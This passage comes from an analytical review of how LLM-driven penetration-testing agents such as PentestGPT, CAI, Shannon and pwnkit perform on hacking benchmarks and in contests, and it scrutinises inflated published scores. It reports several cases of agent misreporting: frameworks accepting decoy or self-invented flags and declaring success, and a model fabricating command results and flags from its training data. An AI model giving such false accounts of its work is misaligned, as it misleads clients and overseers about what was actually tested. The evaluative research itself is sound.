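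The main weakness of the 12-out-of-13 result is that the machines are old, and Deng and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that public walkthroughs may have inflated the scores. They kept walkthroughs out of v2's reference library, but that doesn't remove what the backbone model has already learned. In 2024, the researchers argued that their benchmark was safe from contamination because the machines had come out after 2021 and the models' answers indicated no knowledge of them. Such answers can easily be wrong about what was in the training data.

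Their "real-world deployment" avoids most of this problem. They entered v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in Hack The Box's Season 8, a competition held from May to August 2025. Its 13 machines were new, and their solutions stayed unpublished until the season ended. v2 solved all four easy machines, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones, for a total of 10. It failed on both machines in the top difficulty class, "insane", and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants, or roughly the top 1.2%. Unlike the claim about 670,000 members, this ranking has a date and a named model, and it compares v2 with people who were competing.

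Deng and colleagues don't report how many attempts v2 made at each machine or what help it had from people. They suggest that its perfect record on the easy and medium machines shows it is ready for typical company networks. That goes too far, because every competition machine has a way in and nobody is defending it. They themselves warn that benchmarks measure specific technical skills and don't predict overall effectiveness in real tests, and that v2 has little protection against decoy systems set up to mislead attackers.

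### The mid-2026 comparison

In mid-2026, PentestGPT's developers ran a smaller test, which is recorded in the code history of the project's repository, *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*. They tried the staged version and a single agent on ten medium and hard XBOW exercises, using four models. The staged version succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts and the single agent in 22.

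The result varied by model. Claude Opus solved five exercises with the stages and seven without them. Claude Sonnet solved six with them and four without, because without them it tended to run out of time. GPT-5.5 solved seven either way, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved three with the stages and four without. With ten exercises per model, differences of one or two could easily be chance. The difference in token use is clearer. On the two OpenAI models, the single agent used 13.0 million tokens, about 40% fewer than the 21.8 million used with the stages.

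### Which results can be compared

The backbone model, the degree of autonomy and the test all changed between 2023 and 2026, as the table shows.

| Version | Backbone model | Who ran the commands | Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original copilot | GPT-4 | Human | 2024 benchmark | Not stated | 8 of 13 machines |
| Original copilot | GPT-4 | Human | Active Hack The Box machines | Best of 5 | 5 of 10 machines |
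| Version 1.0 | Not stated | Tool | XBOW benchmark | Not stated | 86.5% |
| v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool | XBOW benchmark | Best of 3 | 91% |
| v2 | GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool | 2024 benchmark | Same in all 3 | 12 of 13 machines |
| v2 | GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool | GOAD | Same in all 3 | 4 of 5 computers |
| v2 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Tool | Hack The Box Season 8 | Not stated | 10 of 13 machines |
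| Staged version, mid-2026 | Four models | Tool | Ten harder XBOW exercises | 1 per model | 21 of 40 attempts |

The safest comparisons are within a single experiment, such as GPT-4 with and without PentestGPT in 2024, or v2 with and without its planner.

Version 1.0 scored 86.5% and v2 scored 91% on the same 104 exercises, a difference of about five exercises. The v2 score varied by 15 percentage points depending on the model and the thinking mode, so without knowing which model version 1.0 used, nobody can tell whether v2's design made any difference. The developers left out the easy exercises when calculating the 52% success rate from mid-2026, so it doesn't show a decline.

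The increase from 8 to 12 machines on the 2024 benchmark is more substantial, but between the two results the models and harness changed and two more years of walkthroughs were published. The human operator may also matter, since the original PentestGPT took over only 5 of the 13 machines when the researchers reran it with GPT-4o for the 2026 paper. There is no v2 figure to compare with the 76% of sub-tasks completed in 2024, because its scoring doesn't count partial progress.

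The two tests on live Hack The Box machines are probably the best evidence of change over time, because both used machines that were current when the tool attacked them. The copilot with GPT-4 solved four of five easy machines and one of five medium ones, with five attempts at each and a person typing the commands. Two years later, v2 with Opus 4.1 ran its own commands and solved all four easy machines and all four medium ones. The numbers are small and the machines were different, but the improvement on medium machines is large. The tests don't show how much of it came from the new harness and how much from the stronger model.

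## What did CAI and the later community tools report?

CAI's developers compared their tool with people, whereas PentestGPT's developers had mostly compared theirs with language models working alone. In their April 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that CAI was on average 11 times faster than humans and 156 times cheaper, and up to 3,600 times faster on some tasks. These figures depend mainly on a few very long human times that probably don't reflect time spent working. CAI's results in live contests are more convincing. Most later projects instead reported a score on the XBOW benchmark, often without saying how many attempts it took.

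### CAI's speed and cost figures

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI's time with that of the fastest human on each of 54 CTF exercises from Hack The Box, VulnHub, several competitions and private collections. The human times add up to 1,278,068 seconds (almost 15 days), about 11 times CAI's total of 112,506 seconds (about 31 hours).

The CAI paper valued human time at €45 ($48.54) an hour, for a total of $17,218. CAI's cost of $109 covers only language-model fees, not the wages of the people who ran CAI and sometimes helped it.

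CAI had one attempt at each exercise and could call the model up to 100 times. However, the researchers used the best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, so a user who chose one combination in advance would probably get worse results. They also counted runs in which a person intervened but don't report how many.

The human times are a bigger problem. For the Hack The Box exercises, they are "first bloods", the time of the first player to solve each exercise. The first blood on SpookyPass, rated "very easy", was almost five days, while CAI took 19 seconds. A very easy exercise shouldn't take a person five days, so the clock was probably running while few people, if any, were trying it. Two other very easy exercises, Alien Cradle and Extraterrestrial Persistence, have first bloods of about 55 hours that differ by exactly one minute, so one player may have solved them one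 right after the other. First bloods can also make humans look faster than they were. The first blood on An Unusual Sighting was 10 seconds, which suggests that the player already had the answer.

The human time for the robotics category is exactly three and a half days. That looks like an estimate, and the researchers don't explain where it came from.

SpookyPass, Alien Cradle, Extraterrestrial Persistence and the robotics category account for 88% of all the human time. Without them, CAI would be about 1.4 times faster than the humans instead of 11 times, and about 21 times cheaper instead of 156 times.

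CAI's measured speed advantage over humans also depends on the choice of average. On 18 Hack The Box exercises, the total human time was 346 times CAI's total. The mean of the 18 individual ratios is about 1,600, because one exercise, SpookyPass, has a ratio of 21,975. The median is 4.5, which is a much better guide to a typical exercise. The "3,600 times" in the paper's abstract apparently refers to a single exercise, Extraterrestrial Persistence, where the ratio was 3,558.

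CAI's advantage also came mostly from the simplest exercises. It was 799 times faster than the humans on very easy exercises. On medium ones it was 11 times faster, or about 1.7 times faster if the robotics category is excluded. It was slightly slower than the humans on easy and hard exercises and clearly slower on the single "insane" one. It was slower at cryptography and at exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

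### CAI on Hack The Box machines

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider Hack The Box's full machines a more realistic test than its single exercises, because players compete much harder to be first. This competition also makes the first-blood times, set by the first human to break into each machine, more meaningful. CAI took a total of 27 hours to break into 11 machines, while the fastest human times for the same machines added up to 16 hours. CAI was faster on only one, a hard machine called BigBang.

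This speed comparison is the least favorable to CAI, but it is probably the best evidence of its skill. Taking 1.7 times as long as the world's fastest player on each machine was a strong result for early 2025. CAI had some human help, though. The researchers say that it solved medium machines by itself, got 80–90% of the way through hard ones on a first run, and could handle "insane" ones with human assistance, but they don't say how often people intervened.

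After seven days on the site, CAI ranked in the top 30 in Spain and the top 500 worldwide. One researcher supervised several copies of CAI working on different machines at the same time, which a human player can't do. The rank therefore reflects the combined output of those copies and the researcher helping them.

CAI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for these machines because that model had done best in an earlier comparison. With a simple agent that could only run commands, Claude solved 19 of 23 selected exercises, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 14 and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 14B, solved 8. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue from o3-mini's result that AI companies understate their models' hacking ability. They also conclude that closed models do better than open-weight ones, which anyone can download. But they count DeepSeek-V3, which solved 13 exercises, as a closed model even though its weights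 are public.

### CAI in live contests

The "AI vs Human" contest, organised by Palisade Research, had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), ranging from very easy to medium difficulty. CAI solved 19 and won $750 as the best AI team. Several other AI teams also solved 19, but CAI ranked first because it submitted its last flag 30 minutes before the next team. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that it was better than its rivals, but the teams' similar high scores are better evidence that AI agents in general could solve challenges of this kind.

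CAI ranked sixth overall after three hours, when its developers stopped it. Human teams then overtook it, and it finished 20th of 403. The developers describe CAI as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision, but do not say how many times people intervened.

In a larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse 2025, CAI captured 30 of 77 flags in the first three hours and was in 22nd place when its developers stopped it. It finished 859th of 8,129 teams, in the top 11%. The April paper's abstract includes the "AI vs Human" placing but omits this one.

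In October 2025, CAI entered a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, an industrial-security company, with more than 1,000 teams. The 34 challenges were about systems that control equipment such as factory machinery. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of them, led between hours 7 and 8, and finished sixth. The top three teams each solved 33. CAI ran mainly on alias1, a security model from Alias Robotics, and occasionally on other companies' models.

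People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave CAI what the researchers call minimal hints. The researchers also took every official hint, although each one reduced the score. In one challenge, the official hint pointed to readable text inside a suspicious program, and CAI found the flag there in less than half a minute. A person submitted it six minutes later.

The researchers report scores before deducting points for hints, so CAI's official total was lower than the 18,900 they give. It's unclear whether CAI would still have been first at hour 7 after the deductions.

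They paused CAI after 24 hours, but this probably had little effect on its result. It had solved nothing since hour 20 and had already failed at both remaining challenges, one of which no team solved.

CAI reportedly scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours, which slowed the average. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points only 10 minutes after CAI, so CAI was about 3% faster than that team.

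The Dragos result is impressive, but it only indirectly measures CAI's ability at penetration testing. Most of the challenges involved analysing evidence, such as suspicious files and recordings of network traffic, and CAI rarely had to break into anything.

### The bug bounty trial

CAI's developers gave two groups a week to find bugs with it in public bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and usually pay for useful reports. The non-professionals reported six bugs, and three leading Spanish bug hunters, whom the developers funded, reported four. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that CAI lets non-professionals find flaws at a rate comparable to that of experts.

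The responses to the reports don't support such a strong conclusion:

| Response | Non-professionals | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 2 | 0 |
| "Informative" | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Out of scope | 0 | 1 |
| Waiting for review | 0 | 3 |
| None listed | 1 | 0 |

The duplicates were probably real flaws, but somebody else had found them first. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the platforms confirmed the bugs as valid, although one platform rejected a report from the non-professionals and others hadn't yet reviewed most of the professionals' reports. The abstract credits the non-professionals with bugs scoring 4.3 to 7.5 on a standard 10-point severity scale, but the non-professionals' bugs scored 5.3 to 7.4. The 4.3 and the 7.5 both came from the professionals.

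The comparison has other weaknesses. The non-professional group included hobbyists and researchers with some experience, and the paper doesn't give the group's size. The trial had no control group working without CAI, so it can't show how much CAI helped. People were also closely involved. To test one mobile app, someone had to connect a specially prepared Android device before CAI could intercept the app's traffic.

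### Scores from the later tools

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues drew their exercises from many sources, but later projects could use a common test, the 104 exercises that XBOW released in November 2024. In *XBOW validation benchmarks*, Waisman (2024) presented the exercises as an answer to inflated claims in the security industry.

The best-known score from an open-source tool is Shannon's. Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* reports that Shannon solved 100 of the 104 exercises with access to their source code. Keygraph first removed clues from the code, such as comments and descriptive file names. Keygraph compares the result with scores of about 85% for leading AI agents and human testers who couldn't see the code, but acknowledges that the conditions were different.

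Access to the source code can make a large difference. On one exercise, pwnkit failed every black-box attempt with every model its developers tried. When they gave it the code, it found a login stored there and retrieved the flag. pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis* calls that exercise impossible without the code. That may be wrong, because FireCompass, a commercial vendor, reports that its agent eventually solved all 104 exercises in black-box mode.

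By "hint-free", Keygraph seems to mean only that the code contained no clues. The pwnkit developers say that Shannon, like other tools with published scores, still received XBOW's short description of each exercise.

Keygraph says it has published full reports and logs for all 104 exercises, and it explains the four failures. In one, Shannon found the vulnerable feature but misidentified the type of flaw and tried the wrong attack. Keygraph doesn't say how many attempts Shannon had or which model it used. The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, named in a February 2026 summary of the project, *Shannon Lite Autonomous AI Pentester Achieves 96% Benchmark Success* (2026).

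Strix's main GitHub page gives no benchmark score. Its website compares Strix with XBOW's commercial product by features, price and Strix's GitHub stars (more than 46,000), which don't measure hacking ability. The blogger theartificialq has scored Strix with different models on some retired Hack The Box machines, but warns that the results come from very few tests.

The pwnkit developers' list of published XBOW scores has no entry for Strix, PentAGI or hackingBuddyGPT, though scores may exist elsewhere. The benchmark would be a poor fit for hackingBuddyGPT, because its exercises are websites and hackingBuddyGPT tries to gain administrator rights on a machine.

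The table includes two results for pwnkit, an open-source tool whose developers published unusually detailed records in 2026.

| Tool and date | Model | Test | Score | Attempts | Source code or hints | Logs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 selected CTF exercises | 19 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| CAI, by April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "AI vs Human" contest | 19 of 20 | Not stated | Some human supervision | Not stated |
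| CAI, October 2025 | Mainly alias1 | Dragos contest | 32 of 34 | Not stated | All official hints, some human hints | Excerpts |
| Shannon, by February 2026 | Probably Claude Sonnet 4.5 | XBOW benchmark, clues removed from code | 100 of 104 | Not stated | Source code | Yes, according to Keygraph |
| pwnkit, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | XBOW benchmark, original copy | 45 of 104 | One run; retries not stated | Not stated | Run number given |
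| pwnkit, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | XBOW benchmark, repaired copy | 91 of 104 | Best result from 74 runs | Settings varied | Partly; some records have expired |
| Strix | – | – | None on the pages above | – | – | – |

### One agent with three scores

The two pwnkit rows describe the same agent. 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* (2026) attributes part of the difference between them to the benchmark itself. When 0sec downloaded the original benchmark in April 2026, 39 of the 104 exercises failed to start on a clean machine. Of those, 36 needed software from an online archive that had since moved.

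pwnkit solved 45 of the exercises that did start. That is 43.3% of all 104 exercises, but 69.2% of the 65 that worked. Both percentages describe the same run and the same 45 flags. The only difference is whether the broken exercises count as failures.

The developers then ran pwnkit on a copy with the broken exercises repaired and the vulnerabilities unchanged, and it solved 91 exercises, or 87.5%. 0sec attributes the differences between the three figures to the copies used, but the number of attempts also changed. On the repaired copy, an exercise counted as solved if pwnkit succeeded in any of 74 runs with various settings. The figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the repairs rather than the extra attempts.

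Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. 0sec estimates that pwnkit has a 20–40% chance of solving most of the harder exercises on each attempt. If the chance is 30% and the attempts are independent, pwnkit would solve such an exercise 97% of the time when given ten attempts. pwnkit once solved an exercise in eight turns, and the developers thought they had found a better configuration, but it failed when they repeated the test with the same settings.

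FireCompass also reports 96.15% on the XBOW benchmark, the same score as Shannon, but its agent used the original exercises, couldn't see the source code and had one attempt at each exercise. That should be a harder test, although the original application titles and file names may have given the agent some clues.

0sec also tried to run pwnkit on Keygraph's version of the benchmark, which would have allowed a closer comparison with Shannon, but the run reached its time limit after about 67 exercises.

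### How projects present their results

Many projects combine successes from different runs into one total. BoxPwnr, another hacking agent in the pwnkit developers' list, solved 101 of the 104 exercises across about ten combinations of model and settings. Its best single model solved 85 (81.7%). Redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab* advertises a perfect score for another tool, but a later session in March 2026 added 16 of the 104 solutions to an earlier total of 88. Combined totals show what a tool can do with repeated tries, but a user who runs it once should expect fewer solutions.

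Projects also choose which exercises to count. The pwnkit project's *Benchmark* listed an early score of 70%, from only ten exercises, in a table next to other tools' results on the full benchmark. It now describes 93 out of 95, or 97.9%, as pwnkit's most defensible black-box result with a single model, but it doesn't explain why nine exercises are missing. If pwnkit failed all nine, the score would be 89.4%.

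Other developers, like CAI's, compare the cost of using a language model with the price of a professional test. Keygraph compares about $16 for Shannon with more than $10,000 for a traditional test, while the February summary puts a full Shannon run at about $50. pwnkit (2026) compares "a few api calls" with a five-figure invoice. Professional testers also agree the scope with the client, judge which findings matter and take responsibility for the result. The model fee covers none of that work, so the saving is smaller than these comparisons suggest.

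Some of the same developers are unusually open about their failures. 0sec reported that a plain version of pwnkit solved four of 14 hard exercises, then three in a repeat run, while versions with new filters for false findings solved none. The developers think the filters also removed correct findings. They gave each version only one attempt per exercise, so they treat the comparison as a rough indication. They also reported that pwnkit once found a decoy flag, declared success and stopped looking. Their scoring program detected that the flag had the wrong format.

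When 0sec recounted pwnkit's results from the saved files, it first counted only 22 black-box solutions, compared with the 91 it had advertised. The counting program had skipped every run that ended with an error, even if pwnkit had already captured flags. The corrected count was 74. 0sec could no longer fully reconstruct the other results because some of the files had expired.

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that it solved 103 of the 104 exercises. It says the score doesn't matter because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what a tester looks for in a web application.

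## Did the reported results hold up when other researchers ran the tools?

Other researchers generally got lower scores than the tools' developers reported, but they rarely repeated a developer's test exactly. They used different models, targets or rules, and sometimes a modified version of the tool, so their results don't prove that any particular published score was wrong. The results are more useful for comparing tools under equal conditions and finding out how the tools fail.

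### PentestGPT in other hands

In an early outside test, *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) ran PentestGPT on 13 VulnHub machines, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as the underlying models. The researchers suspected that human operators had contributed to the tool's original results. In one demonstration, for example, Deng worked out without the tool's help that a firewall was blocking an attack, chose which output to pass to it, and read and ran an exploit without consulting it.

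Isozaki and colleagues therefore set stricter rules. The operator had to give the model the complete source of each web page instead of choosing an excerpt. The model got five attempts at each task, or ten for the first scan. If the model failed a task, the operator supplied the correct commands and their result and moved on, so the researchers could score all 152 tasks. People still operated any programs that had a graphical interface.

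PentestGPT completed 52 tasks (34%) with GPT-4o and 65 (43%) with Llama. Neither model gained administrator rights on any machine without failing at least one task on the way. GPT-4o did best at reconnaissance, completing 29 of 72 tasks, and worst at exploitation, completing 11 of 44. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers added an instruction to Llama's prompts to be "helpful and comprehensive".

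These rates are well below the 76% of sub-tasks reported in the original PentestGPT paper. The machines, models and task lists all differed, so the stricter limits on human help may explain only part of the gap. Memory was also a problem, because each of PentestGPT's modules received only the last five exchanges and the task tree didn't make up for that. On a machine called Symfonos 2, GPT-4o found a password for the remote-login service but had already lost the information that the service existed.

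*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the human operator more directly. On 12 purpose-built web scenarios, PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its instructions and 31% of the time when a program did. Two fully autonomous research tools, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded 6% and 3% of the time. The test was not independent, because Deng was a co-author.

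In September 2026, *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues) compared PentestGPT's old copilot with its newer autonomous framework on three public practice machines. The copilot used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a person typed in its commands without correcting or advising it. The copilot broke into one machine and completed about half the sub-tasks on the other two. The autonomous framework, running on Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three.

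That result supports the developers' claim that the autonomous version is much more capable, but both the model and the harness changed, and all three machines have public walkthroughs. Lovelace and colleagues also excluded runs that ended because the AI company refused a request or because the agent reached its limit while still making progress. Anthropic's safeguards stopped some early runs until the researchers obtained approved access. Excluding these runs makes sense when measuring the agent's reasoning, but an ordinary user would see them as failures.

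### Thirteen frameworks on the same exercises

The most thorough comparison so far is the April 2026 study by Peng and colleagues. They chose 22 of the 104 XBOW exercises (nine easy, nine medium and four hard), leaving out pure puzzles with little practical relevance. They ran all 13 open-source frameworks twice on each exercise, using the same backbone model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. Before each run, they cleared the agent's history and restored the target to its original state.

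Each captured flag earned two points on an easy exercise, three on a medium one and five on a hard one. The maximum over two runs was 130 points. The table gives the number of flags each framework captured and its total score.

| Framework | Easy (18 attempts) | Medium (18 attempts) | Hard (8 attempts) | Score (out of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 18 | 14 | 2 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 13 | 14 | 3 | 83 |
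| XBow-Competition | 17 | 11 | 2 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 14 | 13 | 2 | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | 17 | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 14 | 9 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | 15 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 12 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 9 | 8 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 11 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 9 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 9 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (modified) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Two plain coding agents, which served as baselines, scored 72 and 69.

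The best framework captured 34 of 44 flags (77%), and the median framework captured 23 (52%). Developers of later tools have advertised scores between about 85% and 100% on the full XBOW benchmark, but they usually used stronger models and often allowed more attempts. Changing the model can affect the score considerably. CTFSOLVER's score rose from 88 to 106 when Peng and colleagues switched it to Claude Opus 4.6.

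Small differences in the ranking mean little. CTFSOLVER leads LuaN1aoAgent by five points, the value of a single hard flag, and CHYing in particular often solved an exercise in one run and failed it in the other. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

PentestGPT's last place should be interpreted with more caution. The original tool was a copilot, so Peng and colleagues used a version that another open-source project, GH05TCREW, modified to run by itself. They also used their own combination of a language model and fixed rules to choose which branch of the task tree to work on next. The score of 18 is for this adaptation, and is weak evidence of how well the copilot, version 1.0 or v2 would perform. The comparison didn't include CAI, PentAGI, Strix or Shannon.

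More than 15 people with cybersecurity training spent over four months reading the logs of more than 1,500 runs, including those from follow-up experiments. This often allowed the researchers to trace a poor result to a particular design fault. For example, sub-agent-autopt gave its planner too little information about why a task had failed, so the planner kept assigning nearly the same task. CTFSOLVER did well partly because it ran several agents at once on different suspected weaknesses and stopped the others when one succeeded.

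### Knowledge bases and chained attacks

Some frameworks have a knowledge base, a library of attack techniques that the agent can consult. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from six frameworks and reran them.

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
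| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 |

Cruiser is the clearest case of a library harming an agent's results. Its library included examples of common passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the library, it found the right passwords by its own testing and captured seven more flags. LuaN1aoAgent's gain from 83 to 90 is much weaker evidence of harm, because it reflects one extra easy flag and one extra hard flag, and the agent had consulted its library in only half of the original runs.

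A library can help when it contains the exact attack needed. One exercise used a version of the Apache web server with a publicly known flaw. In 17 of 30 runs, the agent identified the flaw but couldn't build a working exploit for the whole attack. Only CTFSOLVER succeeded both times, because its developers had put a tested exploit for that flaw in its library, but it failed both times without the library.

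Peng and colleagues also examined an exercise that requires the agent to chain weaknesses together, in this case by uploading a file and then using a second weakness to make the website process it. Five of the 30 runs (16.67%) completed the attack. Of the others, 10 didn't find all the weaknesses, 11 found them but didn't combine them, and four tried to combine them but went wrong partway.

That percentage comes from a single exercise, and the coding-agent baselines accounted for two of the five successes. The 13 specialised frameworks succeeded in only 3 of 26 runs, and the researchers consider CTFSOLVER's success largely a coincidence. However, the low rate is mostly due to the shared model. Tinyctfer, CyberStrikeAI and XBow-Competition all failed with DeepSeek but reliably completed the same attack with Claude Opus 4.6.

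### A second look at the XBOW exercises

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether high published success rates on web-hacking exercises were realistic. They built three agents of increasing complexity, rather than running any of the community tools, and tried them on 30 XBOW exercises (10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard). The agents received only the web address of each target and could take up to 50 steps.

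With GPT-5, all three designs solved 19 of the 30 exercises (63%) at least once in three runs. The simplest agent solved only nine with the older GPT-4.1. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 19, in a single run of each exercise.

The count of 19 doesn't show how reliably each agent solved the exercises. The simplest GPT-5 agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs and solved 12 exercises all three times. The most complex one, which had a separate planner and an evaluator to check each proposed action, succeeded in 53 runs and solved 16 exercises all three times. With one run per exercise, rather than three, the expected count falls from 19 to about 15 for the simplest agent and about 18 for the most complex.

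Bouchari and colleagues regard these results as well short of earlier claims of near-human performance. Their step limit may have stopped some successful attacks, and many published scores come from tools that also received XBOW's short description of each exercise. Still, the two outside studies agree on some of the hardest problems. Bouchari and colleagues found that failures clustered in three areas:

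- **Business logic:** mistakes in an application's own rules, such as who may approve an order.
- **Race conditions:** flaws that depend on the exact timing of requests.
- **Blind SQL injection:** attacks on a database whose answers the website never displays directly.

In the main comparison by Peng and colleagues, no framework solved the race-condition exercise or the one that combined blind SQL injection with a file upload.

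### Why runs fail

The PentestGPT v2 paper contains a more systematic study of failures. Deng and colleagues ran five open-source tools (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) and examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each. Two researchers classified the failures separately and then discussed their disagreements.

They classed 42% of the failures as Type A (capability gaps, mostly a missing tool or an incorrect command) and 58% as Type B (planning failures):

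| Planning failure | Share of all 200 failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting an earlier discovery | 18% |
| Committing to one attack too early | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to connect the steps of an attack | 12% |

The overall split of 42% and 58% depends on the mix of tests. On the XBOW benchmark, where most exercises take one to three steps, better tools could resolve 68% of the failures. On the practice company network GOAD, where attacks are longer, 79% of the failures persisted with better tools. The researchers tested part of their explanation by giving PentestGPT better documentation for its tools, which raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38%.

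Deng and colleagues include PentestGPT's original developers, and their conclusion that planning is the main remaining problem supports the case for v2's new planner. Lovelace and colleagues provide some outside support for that conclusion. They gave both versions of PentestGPT an extra memory of what the agent had already explored, and neither version did better. In the failed copilot runs they reviewed, the agent typically had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific plan of attack.

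Peng and colleagues put more emphasis on memory. H-Pentest started summarising its history at only 6,400 tokens, which often removed details before the agent could use them. CHYing kept only the last ten messages when it shortened its history. Its developers also wrote a function for saving discoveries but never connected it to any agent. Tinyctfer often wrote notes, but the researchers found only two runs in which it read them.

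These findings are compatible, because an agent can't use a password that its harness has deleted, but keeping the password doesn't ensure that the agent will try it. Better memory probably helps badly designed tools most, while poor planning limits the better ones.

### False flags and misleading evidence

Eight frameworks accepted a false flag in the tests by Peng and colleagues. The detailed breakdown lists six of them with the shared DeepSeek model. The other two are probably CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, which produced false flags after the researchers switched them to stronger models. CHYing produced false flags on the most exercises, 9 of 22, followed by H-Pentest with 6 and Tinyctfer with 5.

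Most of the errors came from text that resembled a flag. In one exercise, the home page contained an encoded string that decoded to "I'm a Script Kiddie", slang for an unskilled hacker, inside curly brackets. Three frameworks mistook it for the flag. On the chained attack, SickHackShark found a way to make the website process an uploaded file and tested the method with a flag it had made up. When the website displayed the made-up flag, the tool treated it as the real one and stopped.

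The harness caused some of the errors. CHYing's agent wrote a placeholder for a flag in an ordinary message, and the monitoring code submitted it automatically. Developers can fix errors like this with stricter checks. Misread strings are harder to prevent, and they also occurred with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

In an exercise, the scoring program rejects a false flag and the tool loses points. In a real test, the tool would be reporting a break-in that never happened, and the client might spend days looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. The tool might also treat the false result as a success and stop testing, leaving real weaknesses undiscovered. A client who trusted the report could then be worse off than one who knew the test was incomplete.

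Flag-based scoring also ignores most other false alarms, since a tool can make many wrong claims and still get full marks for the right flag. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose comparing every reported finding with a list of weaknesses compiled by experts. This method counts false alarms and gives no extra credit for reporting the same flaw twice. It needs regular human review, because a finding that isn't on the list may be a real flaw the experts missed. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security company.

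Agents can also miss a real weakness because the target's responses mislead them. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop. They placed a program between the agent and the shop that changed some of the shop's responses but left the shop just as vulnerable. They ran five models through Claude Code and compared 225 runs with altered responses to 225 matching runs with unaltered ones. They didn't test the community tools, but PentestGPT's current staged version can also use Claude Code.

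In one test, the shop let the agent log in through SQL injection, but the program replaced the response with an ordinary "invalid password" error. The agent could still have demonstrated the flaw by encoding its request differently. The altered responses led agents to take a median of 14 extra actions, 9 of them repetitions, but no model recovered enough evidence to properly support a report of the flaw.

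The agents coped better when valid evidence was easier to find again. In another test, the program removed a scrambled password from the shop's first login token, but a later login provided the original version. Agents obtained that evidence in 45 of the altered runs and used it in a well-supported report in 44 of them. The SQL injection test shows that a long and busy log isn't proof of a thorough test, but it was especially harsh because the program changed every response that matched its rule. Chen and colleagues also had no human testers for comparison.

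### Benchmark contamination

Most of the practice targets in these studies are at risk of contamination, meaning that the test or its solution may have been in the model's training data.

Peng and colleagues cite an extreme example from research on EnIGMA, an earlier hacking agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a whole sequence of commands and results in one reply without interacting with the target, and some of these replies included file contents or flags from its training data. These invented exchanges appeared in 38.4% of runs on an older set of CTF exercises.

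XBOW tried to reduce the risk by commissioning new exercises and adding canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help AI companies find the files and exclude them from training data. This works only if the companies filter for the strings, and filtering will miss walkthroughs that omit them. Some researchers rename targets so that models can't identify them by name, but a model may still reproduce the method of attack from its training data.

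Peng and colleagues checked in the logs that the agents had gone through a complete series of steps to reach each flag. That should expose a flag recited from memory, but it can't show whether the agent worked out the steps or remembered them from a walkthrough.

Contamination, where a model has seen the solutions in training, generally raises scores, so it can't explain why outside researchers got low ones. PentestGPT did poorly in 2024 even though Isozaki and colleagues had chosen machines with several public walkthroughs. Contamination is a bigger problem for evidence of progress, such as the three successful break-ins that Lovelace and colleagues reported, because newer models may have seen more of the solutions.

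### Against professionals on a real network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) avoided published solutions by testing on a live university network with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least 10 hours looking for weaknesses. They also ran six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, their own new open-source tool. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that can create any number of helper agents, and a separate module that checks findings before submitting them.

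Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical skill required to find and exploit it. The table shows selected results.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
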